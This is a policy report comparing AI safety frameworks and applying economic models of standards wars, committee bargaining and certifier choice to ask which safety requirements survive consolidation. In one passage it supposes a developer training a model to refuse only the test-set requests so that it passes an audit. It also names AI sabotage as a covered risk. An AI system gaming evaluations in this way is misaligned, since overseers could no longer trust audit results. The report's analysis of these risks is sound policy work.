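# Which features of AI safety frameworks survive when competing standards consolidate

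## AI safety frameworks, their requirements and what consolidation means

An AI safety framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and limit the risks of AI systems. Companies that build these systems write their own frameworks, and governments, legislatures and standards bodies write frameworks for other organisations to follow. Most frameworks now in use date from 2023 or later. They overlap a good deal, and a developer that sells in several countries may have to follow four or five that use different terms for roughly the same duties. Following them all takes time and money, so there is steady pressure to have fewer of them.

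Competing frameworks consolidate when one replaces the others, when they merge, or when they come to count as interchangeable. Requirements can disappear or gain force in the process. A common worry is that requirements that are easy to audit push out those that would make AI systems safer. Testing this requires knowing what the frameworks contain and defining what it would mean for a requirement to survive.

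### Four kinds of framework

Some frameworks bind only the company that wrote them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own, and the automation of research. Under it, the company publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months and keeps a senior officer in charge of the policy. The board can change the policy after consulting a trust that has a say in who sits on the board. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve developers with similar policies as of December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

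A government can also publish a framework and make its use voluntary. The best-known example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF, 2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is meant for any sector. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into categories and subcategories that describe desired outcomes. Users may choose among them. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and no one issues a certificate for carrying them out. NIST is now revising the text, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A framework can evidently lose features because of a political order, even without a competing standard.

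ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It covers an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews, and it follows the pattern of older ISO standards for quality and information security. The practical difference from the AI RMF is that an organisation can obtain a certificate, as Wolters Kluwer's *Key differences between ISO 42001 and NIST AI RMF* (2026), a guide from a seller of audit software, points out. (The guide also lists certification among the standard's requirements. It is optional; a company can follow the standard and never call in an auditor.)

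Certification is an outside body's statement that an organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authority's statement that the certifying body is competent to do that work. Attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on claims the organisation makes about itself, so it covers only what the organisation chose to claim. For ISO/IEC 42001, according to the vendor Flux Point Studios, an accredited body audits the management system against the standard's clauses and the applicable controls in its annex, issues a certificate and returns every year. The certificate covers the management system, so a company could hold one and still release a model that fails a given safety test.

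The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Many of these duties are broad. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, it receives a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume it has met the part of the law that the standard covers. Until such standards exist for general-purpose models, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the code doesn't carry this presumption.

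These kinds of framework influence one another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes developers' own frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. So a clause that began as one company's promise can become a statutory duty or be left out of the law.

### Five classes of requirement

It helps to sort requirements by what they demand, regardless of source. The examples below draw on the texts already introduced and three others. The first is SB 53, California's law on developers of the most advanced models. The second is the pledge that sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The third is a list of security measures from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its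 policy's update page.

| Class | What it demands | A real clause | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and documents | A role, policy, record or review | Roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk "are documented and are clear" to staff | AI RMF, Govern 2.1, from NIST |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Telling outsiders about risks, practices or failures | A large developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website | SB 53, quoted by METR |
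| Specified controls | A named safeguard | Access to model weights needs a hardware authentication prompt, a justification and an employee's approval | Security plans of Anthropic |
| Tests with a pass mark or risk limit | A result on the right side of a line | A system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" | AI RMF, Measure 2.6, from NIST |
| Stop conditions | A halt, delay or withdrawal on a stated finding | Companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds | Seoul pledge, clause IV, from AGORA |

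A clause in a demanding class may still require little. The security measures in the table are concrete, but Anthropic labelled the list non-binding. Measure 2.6 sets a risk limit but gives no number. Another subcategory, Map 1.5, leaves each organisation to determine its own tolerance, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) confirms that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation that tolerates high risk can therefore meet the limit. Each company likewise sets its own Seoul thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

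A pause is not, on its own, evidence that a stop condition worked, because a company can also choose to pause when no stop condition requires it. Developers do cross, or fail to rule out crossing, their written thresholds. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills in its framework. In the passages that METR quotes, the framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy explicitly leaves it free to pause in cases that its written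 commitments do not cover.

Two further features, who checks compliance and what happens after a failure, apply across all five classes. The AI RMF assigns no particular body to check compliance and sets no particular consequence for failure. A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can lose its certificate, which matters if customers ask for one. Under the AI Act, regulators can impose fines tied to worldwide turnover.

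Anthropic's arrangements are more elaborate. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on those reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. This review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also provides for outside review of its risk analysis, but guarantees it only when a risk report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make that decision.

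### Auditable and substantive are not opposites

In this report, a requirement is auditable if an outsider can check it against evidence and two competent auditors would reach the same verdict. It is substantive if it constrains the system or its release, and not only the paperwork around it. A process requirement instead demands a procedure, role, document or review, whatever the result. Requirements can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, though people who worry about box-ticking often talk as though being auditable conflicts with being substantive.

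| | Auditable | Hard to audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantive** | A made-up but typical limit: a model may answer at most 1% of the dangerous requests in a fixed test set | Before it proceeds, in one scenario, Anthropic will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" |
| **Process only** | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | In the Seoul text that AGORA reproduces, risk assessments "should consider model capabilities" and context |

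Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy shows the difference in practice. The company reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, a lapse that is easy to establish from the dates. It also reported that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish a required safety buffer, a sixfold margin in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one. The buffer was the more substantive requirement, but Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of it. Although the policy specified a number, the requirement was not auditable because no one had a reliable way to measure the margin.

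The top-left cell is the attractive one, but it is hard to find requirements that belong there and hard to keep them there. NIST warns that measures of risk can be oversimplified or gamed. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse the requests in the test set and little else, and the model would still pass the audit. Anthropic says it moved away from fixed lists of controls for future models because they proved "overly rigid", and it now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. Two auditors would probably not judge such a requirement alike.

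### Three routes to consolidation

The simplest route to consolidation is displacement, in which one framework gains users until the others stop mattering. This happens because customers ask for the framework by name or because a law favours it. A presumption of conformity gives companies a strong reason to adopt the favoured framework, since a company that uses any other method has to prove compliance for itself. The distinctive requirements of the losing frameworks then stop applying to anyone, even though their texts have not changed.

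Rivals can also negotiate a common text. The Seoul pledge is a loose example. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, accepted one set of outcomes while keeping their own frameworks for reaching them. Every clause needs enough support to stay in, and the parties can trade one clause for another or agree on vaguer wording that all of them can sign.

The least visible route to consolidation is the crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Nobody has to give anything up, but if a customer or regulator accepts the match, an organisation that has met one framework gets credit for the other, and the two become interchangeable. West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, used a crosswalk to compare the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify. They found significant commonalities, regarded the frameworks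 as complementary, and urged further alignment.

A crosswalk's usefulness depends on what its matches mean. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a NIST guide to making crosswalks for cybersecurity and privacy, observes that many existing ones do not characterise the relationship between matched items. A user therefore cannot tell whether two matched controls are equivalent, whether one is a part or a precondition of the other, or whether they only overlap. For example, NIST's crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the subcategory on matching the level of risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance with the ISO clauses on AI risk assessment and AI risk treatment. The pairing shows a user which clauses to read, but it does not establish that an organisation which satisfies them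 has satisfied the subcategory.

Some crosswalks are more precise. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which links the AI RMF to a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, labels each pair with a term from set theory. It marks the AI RMF's first governance category as a "subset of" one control, so meeting that control should cover the whole category, but it says the same category only "intersects with" another. An intersection guarantees much less, because if A overlaps with B, an organisation can meet B entirely through the part that lies outside A. Chaining mappings weakens the guarantee further, since A can overlap with B, and B with C, while A and C have nothing in common. For example, if a requirement to run a test is matched to a requirement to have a testing procedure, organisations can stop running the test even though the text of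 both requirements stays the same.

### When a requirement has survived

Checking whether a requirement survived consolidation means comparing the texts from before and after to see whether it is still there, and then whether the remaining clause is at least as strong as the original. A clause's strength depends on its verb (shall, should or may), whether the duty applies to the system or to a document about it, who sets the required level, what exceptions are allowed, who checks compliance, and what happens if the requirement is not met.

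Risk thresholds are a good test case because they appear in three texts written within about eighteen months. In the Seoul pledge, companies undertook to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and it "should be possible" to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Under the measure METR quotes from the EU's code of practice, signatories "will" define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". Thresholds survive in all three texts, but the requirements attached to them differ. The EU's wording is firmer on measurement. SB 53 only requires the developer to describe an approach, but it also obliges the developer to "implement" and "comply with" what it has published, which gives even a lax threshold legal force.

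The second step can also reverse a first impression. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version still has commitments to delay but ties them to what competitors are doing, a change that a search for the word "delay" would miss.

Comparisons also need to cover both legal and voluntary documents, because a requirement missing from a company's legal document may remain in its voluntary one, where the company can drop it more easily. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and kept its older framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its policy.

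### What one might expect to find

There are three serious expectations about the effects of consolidation. The pessimistic one is that it removes substantive requirements. Parties to a merger can agree on roles and records more easily than on a limit that one of them might not meet, and auditors prefer work they can defend with evidence. If this is right, governance and disclosure clauses should survive mergers intact, while risk limits and stop conditions should disappear or become requirements to have a process.

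Others expect consolidation to make substantive requirements enforceable. A developer can rewrite a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and a strict developer may lose ground to a lax one. Anthropic makes a version of this argument. It declines to commit alone to the recommendations it makes for the whole industry, and it wants third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. On this view, the consolidated standard should keep limits and stop conditions, perhaps fewer of them, with firmer wording and real penalties.

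Finally, a framework's wording may matter less than who checks compliance and who pays them. An auditor whose income depends on the company under audit has reason to interpret a strict clause leniently, while an independent auditor may get useful results even from a vague one. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers reflect this concern. They exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and any team whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. If these are the main influence, similar texts should produce different results under different auditors, and comparing clauses alone would leave most of the outcome unexplained.

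## Economic models of how one standard wins and becomes hard to leave

Economists began to model contests between standards in the 1980s, when makers of computers and video recorders were selling incompatible products. Their central idea is the network effect, the benefit a user of a standard gets from others using it too. If that benefit is large, a standard can win because many people already use it or because people expect others to, and a better rival may never catch on. The models mostly describe one standard displacing another, though they are also somewhat relevant to crosswalks between standards.

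### Where the gain from other users comes from

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three sources of network effects. A telephone is worth more when more people have one. A computer is worth more when many people own the same type, because programmers write more software for it. A common make of car is easier to get repaired, because more mechanics know it and stock its parts. They add in a footnote that buyers may take a large market share as a sign of quality.

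Among risk frameworks, mutual recognition is the closest equivalent to the telephone's direct network effect. If two companies, or two countries' regulators, accept the same certificate, neither has to repeat the other's review. Most of the other gains from a widely used framework are indirect. Once many suppliers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, buyers can ask for it in vendor questionnaires. Software sellers build tools around its clauses, trainers teach auditors to check them, and insurers can start comparing the claims of certified and uncertified firms. A company that picks an obscure framework may have to pay an auditor to learn it first.

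These parallels are plausible, and economists have extended the idea beyond products before. Schrepel (2024), in *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions*, applies increasing returns, Arthur's term for payoffs that grow with use, to institutions. But the network effects could still be weak, and their strength matters a great deal in what follows.

### Expectations can pick the winner

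In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose a brand before they know how many others will choose it. Each buyer is willing to pay a basic amount, which varies by person, plus v(y), the value of belonging to a network expected to have y members. Firms then decide how much to sell, taking those expectations as given. Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which these expectations are correct.

Often several outcomes pass that test, even when the brands are identical and cost the same to make. An equal split always passes, and a monopoly passes if the network effect is strong enough. Let M be the most that any buyer would pay for the product without a network. In the model's units, one firm can hold the whole market if v(M) is at least M, meaning that a network of M people is worth at least M to each member. The firm then sells at least M units. A newcomer that nobody expects to succeed could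 charge only M minus total sales, which is zero or less, so it stays out. If buyers had expected the newcomer to dominate, the other firm would have stayed out for the same reason.

This makes announcements unusually important for frameworks. A credible hint that a regulator will recognise one framework could lead companies to adopt it before the regulator acts, and their adoption would then make recognition more likely.

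### How a chance lead becomes permanent

Katz and Shapiro's model has a single period, so it cannot show how a market gets to one outcome or another. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper that became a widely cited article in 1989, supplied the missing process. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer standard A and half prefer B. Each chooses once, keeps its choice, and receives

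payoff = own fit + r × number of existing users,

where r is the gain from each existing user.

Suppose some firms value standard A's fit 10 points above B's, others prefer B equally strongly, and each existing user adds 0.5 points to a standard's value. A firm that prefers A will choose B only if B has more than 10 / 0.5 = 20 more users than A. As long as neither standard leads by more than 20, every firm chooses the standard that fits it better, and the lead goes up or down by one as if by coin toss. When the lead reaches 21, even firms that prefer the other standard join the leader, so the lead can only grow. Arthur proves that with steadily increasing returns, this tipping eventually happens with probability one.

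A larger r brings the tipping point closer. In the table, the difference in fit stays at 10 points, and a firm facing an exact tie follows its own taste.

| Gain per existing user (r) | Lead that tips the market | Average adoptions before tipping, if firms' tastes split evenly | Chance that B wins if 55% of firms prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41 | 1,681 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 441 | 1.5% |
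| 1 | 11 | 121 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 23% |

By a standard result for coin-toss walks, the average wait is the square of the lead, so doubling r cuts the wait to roughly a quarter. The last column uses a gambler's-ruin formula from *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement of the model. That paper's separate formula for an even split labels B's chance as A's. When r is small, lock-in takes hundreds of adoptions, which gives the majority's taste time to show, but when r is large, a short run of luck can decide the winner first. In simulations from the dissertation *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the more a technology improved with use, the sooner the market locked in and the more often it locked in an inferior option.

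A head start also matters more as r rises. If tastes split evenly and A begins with ten users while B has none, A wins 74% of the time when r is 0.5 and 95% when r is 1. The strength of users' preferences matters too. If A's supporters prefer its fit by 10 points and B's supporters prefer B's by only 5, then at r = 0.5 A needs a lead of 11 users to win over B's supporters, while B needs a lead of 21 to win over A's, so A wins about two-thirds of the time.

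After the market tips, the subsidy needed to draw firms away from the leader grows with its lead. At a lead of 21, just over half a point would bring a natural supporter of B back to it. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 40 points per firm. Arthur concludes that small subsidies to the losing option have no effect, but large ones can swing the market and drive out the leader. A government that wants a more demanding framework to prevail would therefore do far better to act early.

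Arthur's result depends on each new user adding to the payoff without limit. If the gains level off, Arthur notes, two technologies can share a market. The gains seem likely to level off for audit frameworks, because once the first fifty trained auditors have made a framework usable, the next fifty mostly shorten the wait for an audit. In the example, if users beyond the fifteenth added nothing, the network could never be worth more than 7.5 points. That is too little to overcome a 10-point difference in fit, so both standards would survive indefinitely.

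### Staying too long and leaving too soon

Farrell and Saloner asked when users would abandon an established standard for a better one. Their first paper on this, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), shows that firms deciding in turn will all switch if every firm wants the whole industry to move and every firm knows this. The last firm will switch if the others have. Each earlier firm can foresee that those after it will follow, so even the first firm is confident enough to switch.

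The reasoning fails if firms are unsure what the others want. Each may be willing to switch once others have started but unwilling to go first, so they all stay with a standard none of them prefers. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. Talking helps when the firms want the same thing, but it can make inertia worse when they don't.

Even fully informed companies may not move to a better standard when the change has to be gradual. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies a market with an installed base, meaning the users, auditors, tools and contracts already committed to a standard. Early adopters of the new standard bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible. Suppose 100 companies use A, ten new companies arrive each year, and each user again adds 0.5 points to a standard's value. B fits every newcomer 10 points better. A's network is worth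 50 points from the start, so even if all newcomers choose B, B takes eight years to become as attractive as A. A newcomer that needs a widely accepted certificate this year will sensibly choose A, and if all newcomers do so, B never builds a network.

The opposite error, excess momentum, comes from the same installed base. Newcomers who choose B ignore the harm to the hundred companies still using A, which gradually lose their auditors and software suppliers to other work. The new standard can then win even if old users lose more than new ones gain. So a framework can stay in use, or replace an older one, without being good.

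Switching costs, as well as network effects, keep users on a standard. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey the literature on both. A user would face switching costs even if nobody else had adopted a standard. To change frameworks, a company may have to rewrite its policies, retrain its staff, pay for a new audit and renegotiate contracts that name the old certificate. If these switching costs total 15 points and the new framework is only 10 points better, the company keeps its old one. This is lock-in, where switching costs exceed the benefit of moving to a better standard. A start-up with no framework yet doesn't face these costs, so a new framework may attract young companies more easily than established ones.

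### Who is likely to win

*The art of standards wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) gives managers a list of seven assets that help a firm win a contest between standards. Each asset has a fair counterpart in risk frameworks, although the list was not written with them in mind.

| Asset | Counterpart for a risk framework | Who seems well placed |
|---|---|---|
| Control over an installed base | Organisations and auditors already using a related standard | ISO, through its quality and security standards |
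| Intellectual property rights | Copyright in the text and control over who may use it | ISO; NIST lets anyone use its text |
| Ability to innovate | Skill at revising tests as AI systems change | AI developers and specialist testers |
| First-mover advantages | An early text that others cite and copy | NIST and Anthropic, both from 2023 |
| Manufacturing capabilities | Capacity to carry out many audits cheaply | Certification bodies |
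| Strength in complements | Software, training and crosswalks | Sellers of compliance software |
| Brand name and reputation | Recognition by buyers and regulators | ISO and NIST |

ISO/IEC 42001 looks strong on this list, and a single developer's framework looks weak on most of it except technical skill. Only the ability to innovate has much to do with whether a framework makes AI systems safer. The list also leaves out legislative backing, which may be the most important asset here. A presumption of conformity can give a framework users before it has a brand or an installed base.

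Shapiro and Varian also recommend two tactics. Pre-emption means building an early lead so that positive feedback works in one's favour. Managing expectations means persuading buyers that one's own standard will win, for example by gathering allies and announcing products in advance. Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model shows why both can work, since even a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. A framework's backers might similarly offer a year of cheap audits, or list well-known companies that have promised to adopt an unfinished text, and they could do either even if the text were poor.

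*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) distinguishes three situations by what each of two rival firms wants. In the first, both would rather compete for the whole market than share a standard, because the winner gains a lot. They race for early users and try to win over suppliers of complementary products. In the second, both want a common standard but each wants it to be its own, so they negotiate, threatening to keep separate standards and offering concessions such as a hybrid design. In the third, a small firm wants compatibility with a large one that does not want it, so the large firm may use its legal rights or change its technology often to keep the small one out.

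Framework sponsors could fit any of these descriptions. Two companies selling rival AI safety certificates have reason to fight. Two governments whose exporters complain about duplicate audits have reason to agree, though each would prefer the other to adapt. A small research group that wants its tests accepted as evidence under a large standard is in the weak position of Besen and Farrell's small firm. If sponsors fight, a demanding clause survives or disappears with its whole framework, but if they negotiate, its sponsor can give it up to reach agreement.

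### Crosswalks as converters

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways for users to get compatible products: separate adoption decisions, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and converters or multi-homing. A converter gives users of one standard some of the benefits of another, as a plug adapter does. Multi-homing means using several standards at once. Crosswalks between frameworks are converters, since a supplier can use one to reach a buyer who asked for a different framework.

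A converter changes when a market tips because a framework's value then depends on the number of compatible users. *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) defines a network effect in the same terms. In the earlier example, the firm values A's better fit at 10 points, and each user adds 0.5. Suppose a crosswalk acts as a converter and gives adopters of either framework 60% of the benefit of the other's users. A lead of one user is now worth 0.2 points instead of 0.5, so B must lead by more than 50 users, not 20, before the firm switches. A partial crosswalk can therefore keep a smaller framework in use for longer.

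If buyers accept the crosswalk completely, a framework gains no advantage from its lead, and each company picks whichever framework suits it best. That would be a good outcome for plugs, but it creates a problem for safety frameworks. When a lax framework earns the same credit as a strict one, a company that wants to save money will choose the lax one, and the strict framework's extra clauses will bind only the companies that would have adopted them voluntarily.

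In Katz and Shapiro's account, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility because they would lose part of their advantage, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. A large firm can veto a common standard, since everyone who is to join must agree to it, but a single firm can build an adapter alone. Similarly, anyone can publish a crosswalk from a small framework to a large one, and the small framework's sponsor has the strongest reason to do so. The remaining obstacle is persuading buyers or regulators to accept it.

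Katz and Shapiro also find that when a move to full compatibility raises the industry's total profit, it benefits society, provided the costs of compatibility are fixed. Partial compatibility is less benign, because the firms inside the arrangement ignore the losses of firms outside it. But Katz and Shapiro measure society's benefit as the combined gains of buyers and sellers. People harmed by an unsafe AI system may be neither, so this result does not show that merging AI safety frameworks is good for the public.

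### Where the analogy is weak

In Arthur's model each adopter buys one technology, and in Katz and Shapiro's each consumer buys at most one brand, but a company can hold several certificates at once. Suppose a company already follows standard A and finds that many potential customers use standard B. If access to them is worth 30 points and complying with B as well costs 18, the company gains 12 points by adding B and has no need to abandon A. When following several standards at once (multi-homing) is cheap, the market tips less strongly toward one standard. This suggests that several frameworks could coexist for a long time, with companies complaining about the cost of complying with all of them.

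A crosswalk, which gives a company credit under one framework for satisfying another, avoids wasteful duplicate audits but can weaken safety requirements. A company that must satisfy both frameworks has to meet the stricter clause wherever they overlap, but a crosswalk often lets it meet only the weaker one.

The theory of chance leads also depends on a long sequence of small, independent adopters, 441 on average in the worked example. The thousands of businesses that use AI and could seek certification might fit that description, but the twelve developers in METR's count don't. So few companies can watch one another, talk, and lobby the same legislators, so luck in the order of arrival probably explains little about which framework prevails among them.

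Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists have modelled network effects badly and have been too quick to see market failure in them, because ownership and contracts can often solve the problem. The owner of a better standard, for example, can pay early adopters to join and recover the money later. The owner of a framework could also waive its fees, or large customers could agree to change their questionnaires on the same day. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, Arthur's examples exaggerate how often markets get stuck with a standard that is bad for its users.

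Their remedy works only among people who can make contracts with one another, however, and much of the benefit of AI safety goes to outsiders. Suppose A costs each company 10 points less to follow than B, while B prevents harm to the public worth 100 points for each company that adopts it. Every company would choose A, even without a chance early lead, and subsidising the first few adopters of B would not help for long. B would start to win only if companies bore more than a tenth of the harm, through legal liability, insurance premiums or lost customers. This seems a more serious problem for safety frameworks than accidental lock-in, because it always favours the less safe standard, whereas luck would sometimes favour the safer one.

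### The contents of the winning text

In all these models, a standard is a single object with a single value to each user, so Arthur's mathematics would be the same whether A and B were railway gauges or risk frameworks. A clause such as a stop condition affects the result only by making the whole framework more or less attractive to adopters. The models can therefore help explain why one framework displaces another, but not which clauses the winning text will contain or what happens when rivals negotiate a common text clause by clause.

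In these models, the owner of a winning text could change it, within limits, without losing users. If the text leads by 100 users and each adds 0.5 points of value, the lead is worth 50 points, so even a company that prefers the rival's fit by 10 points is 40 points better off staying. The owner could add a costly test or a firm risk limit, and no company would gain by leaving on its own as long as the extra burden stayed below 40 points. The same margin would let the owner delete a safety requirement without losing the users who valued it.

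## Economic models of which requirements survive negotiation and audit

Before a requirement changes anything about an AI system, the parties negotiating a common text have to accept it, companies have to choose a framework and a certifier that apply it, and auditors have to be able to tell whether a company has met it. Economists have studied all of these steps, mostly for technical standards, eco-labels and wages. Unlike the models of network effects, these models of bargaining, certification and pay can distinguish strict terms from lax ones.

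### Clauses that any party can veto

Suppose six companies are merging their frameworks and will keep a clause only if all of them accept it. Each company has a 95% chance of accepting a typical process clause, such as a duty to keep a risk register, and a 60% chance of accepting a stop condition. If they decide independently, the process clause has about a 74% chance of surviving (0.95⁶). The stop condition has about a 5% chance (0.6⁶), even though each company is more likely than not to accept it.

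| Votes needed, out of six | Process clause passes | Stop condition passes |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 74% | 5% |
| Five | 97% | 23% |
| Four | 99.8% | 54% |

The numbers are invented, but any unanimity rule magnifies small differences in support, and the effect grows with the size of the group. With twelve companies, the process clause would still have a 54% chance of unanimous support, while the stop condition would have only a 0.2% chance.

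Standards bodies rarely require unanimity. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) quote ISO's definition of consensus, which calls for the "absence of sustained opposition" from any important interest. They add that a two-thirds majority of ISO's voting members can approve a draft international standard. In practice, a clause at ISO therefore falls somewhere between the top and bottom rows of the table.

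The calculation also assumes that companies decide independently. Developers in one industry often have the same reasons to dislike a clause, and if all six always agreed, the stop condition would survive 60% of the time. Companies can also trade, so one that would lose 4 points from a stop condition should still accept it in a package that brings 6 points from mutual recognition of audits. The sponsor of a strict clause therefore has good reason to tie it to something the others want.

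### Holding out in committee

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, whose members talk before anyone commits, with a market in which one firm moves first and others may follow. The committee is slower but more likely to settle on a common standard, and it performs better even when the delay is taken into account. A hybrid, in which members keep negotiating but any of them may go ahead alone, performs better still. This is similar to how a government might write one draft into law while a committee is still debating it.

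Farrell and Simcoe model the delay in more detail. Two sponsors each know the quality of their own proposal but not of the other's. They can't compromise or pay each other to give in, so they wait until one concedes. If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor receives Wq and the loser receives Lq, with W larger than L. Vested interest is the relative gap between these payoffs, v = (W − L)/L. A sponsor with a good proposal gains more by holding out, so the better proposal wins, but the wait grows with v.

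The harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of a better choice. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Tossing a coin immediately gives an average quality of 0.50. If the winner receives 1.5 times as much as the loser, holding out gives an average of 0.59 after discounting for delay. If the winner receives three times as much, that average falls to 0.46. Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral member break the deadlock after a while. A government deadline could also break it, provided an agency will make the choice if the industry doesn't agree in time.

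"Quality" here means value to the negotiating parties, and in the model their patience depends entirely on it. Farrell and Simcoe concede that patience can have other sources. Large firms often need a common standard less than small ones do, so they can wait longer and may win with a worse proposal. A developer that is happy to have no common framework could similarly outlast the supporters of a stop condition.

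The model rules out compromise, so it can't show a committee weakening a clause. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) allows for concessions and includes data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Simcoe followed about 2,600 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was becoming commercial. Simcoe measured vested interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

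The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review but are not binding. Simcoe used them as a comparison group, since companies have little reason to fight over them. Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the non-binding documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard. Comparing only documents from the same working group lowers the estimate to 5.4 days, and correcting for drafts that change track during review raises it to 12.3.

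For safety frameworks, the shift from proposed standard to non-binding document may matter more than the delay. IETF participants told Simcoe that drafts meant as standards sometimes end up as non-binding documents, but that the reverse does not happen. One protocol for looking up computers' names on a local network went through 48 revisions as a prospective standard before the IETF published it as "informational". A contested stop condition could likewise move into guidance or an optional annex, where the same wording would no longer be binding.

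In most of Simcoe's estimates, academic and non-profit authors also waited three to six months longer to get their standards approved. Simcoe attributes this to their having less to offer in return for support. Independent safety researchers who want a strict clause in an industry text could have the same difficulty.

### Choosing who certifies

A company that wants a certificate can often choose who issues it. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) conclude that sponsors of weak products choose tougher certifiers and make more concessions to users than sponsors of attractive products do. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more people, which sponsors of weak products need. An attractive product can win users with a lenient certifier's approval and few concessions.

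*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) bases its model on a user's benefit of a + b + c, where a is the strength everyone can see, b is hidden quality only the certifier discovers, and c is the value of the sponsor's concessions. Users adopt the product if they expect the total to be at least zero.

Suppose the hidden quality b is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10. A sponsor with a = −2 needs users to expect a hidden quality of at least 2. A certifier with a pass mark of −6 is tough enough, because the average between −6 and 10 is 2, and the sponsor has an 80% chance of approval. A sponsor with a = −6 needs users to expect a hidden quality of at least 6, so it has to go to a certifier with a pass mark of 2, where its chance of approval is 40%.

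Now suppose either sponsor can make a concession worth 2 points to users by giving up a quarter of its profit. The weaker sponsor could then use a more lenient certifier and raise its chance from 40% to 60%, which would more than make up for the lost profit. The stronger sponsor's chance would rise from 80% to 100%, which would not be enough to make up for the loss.

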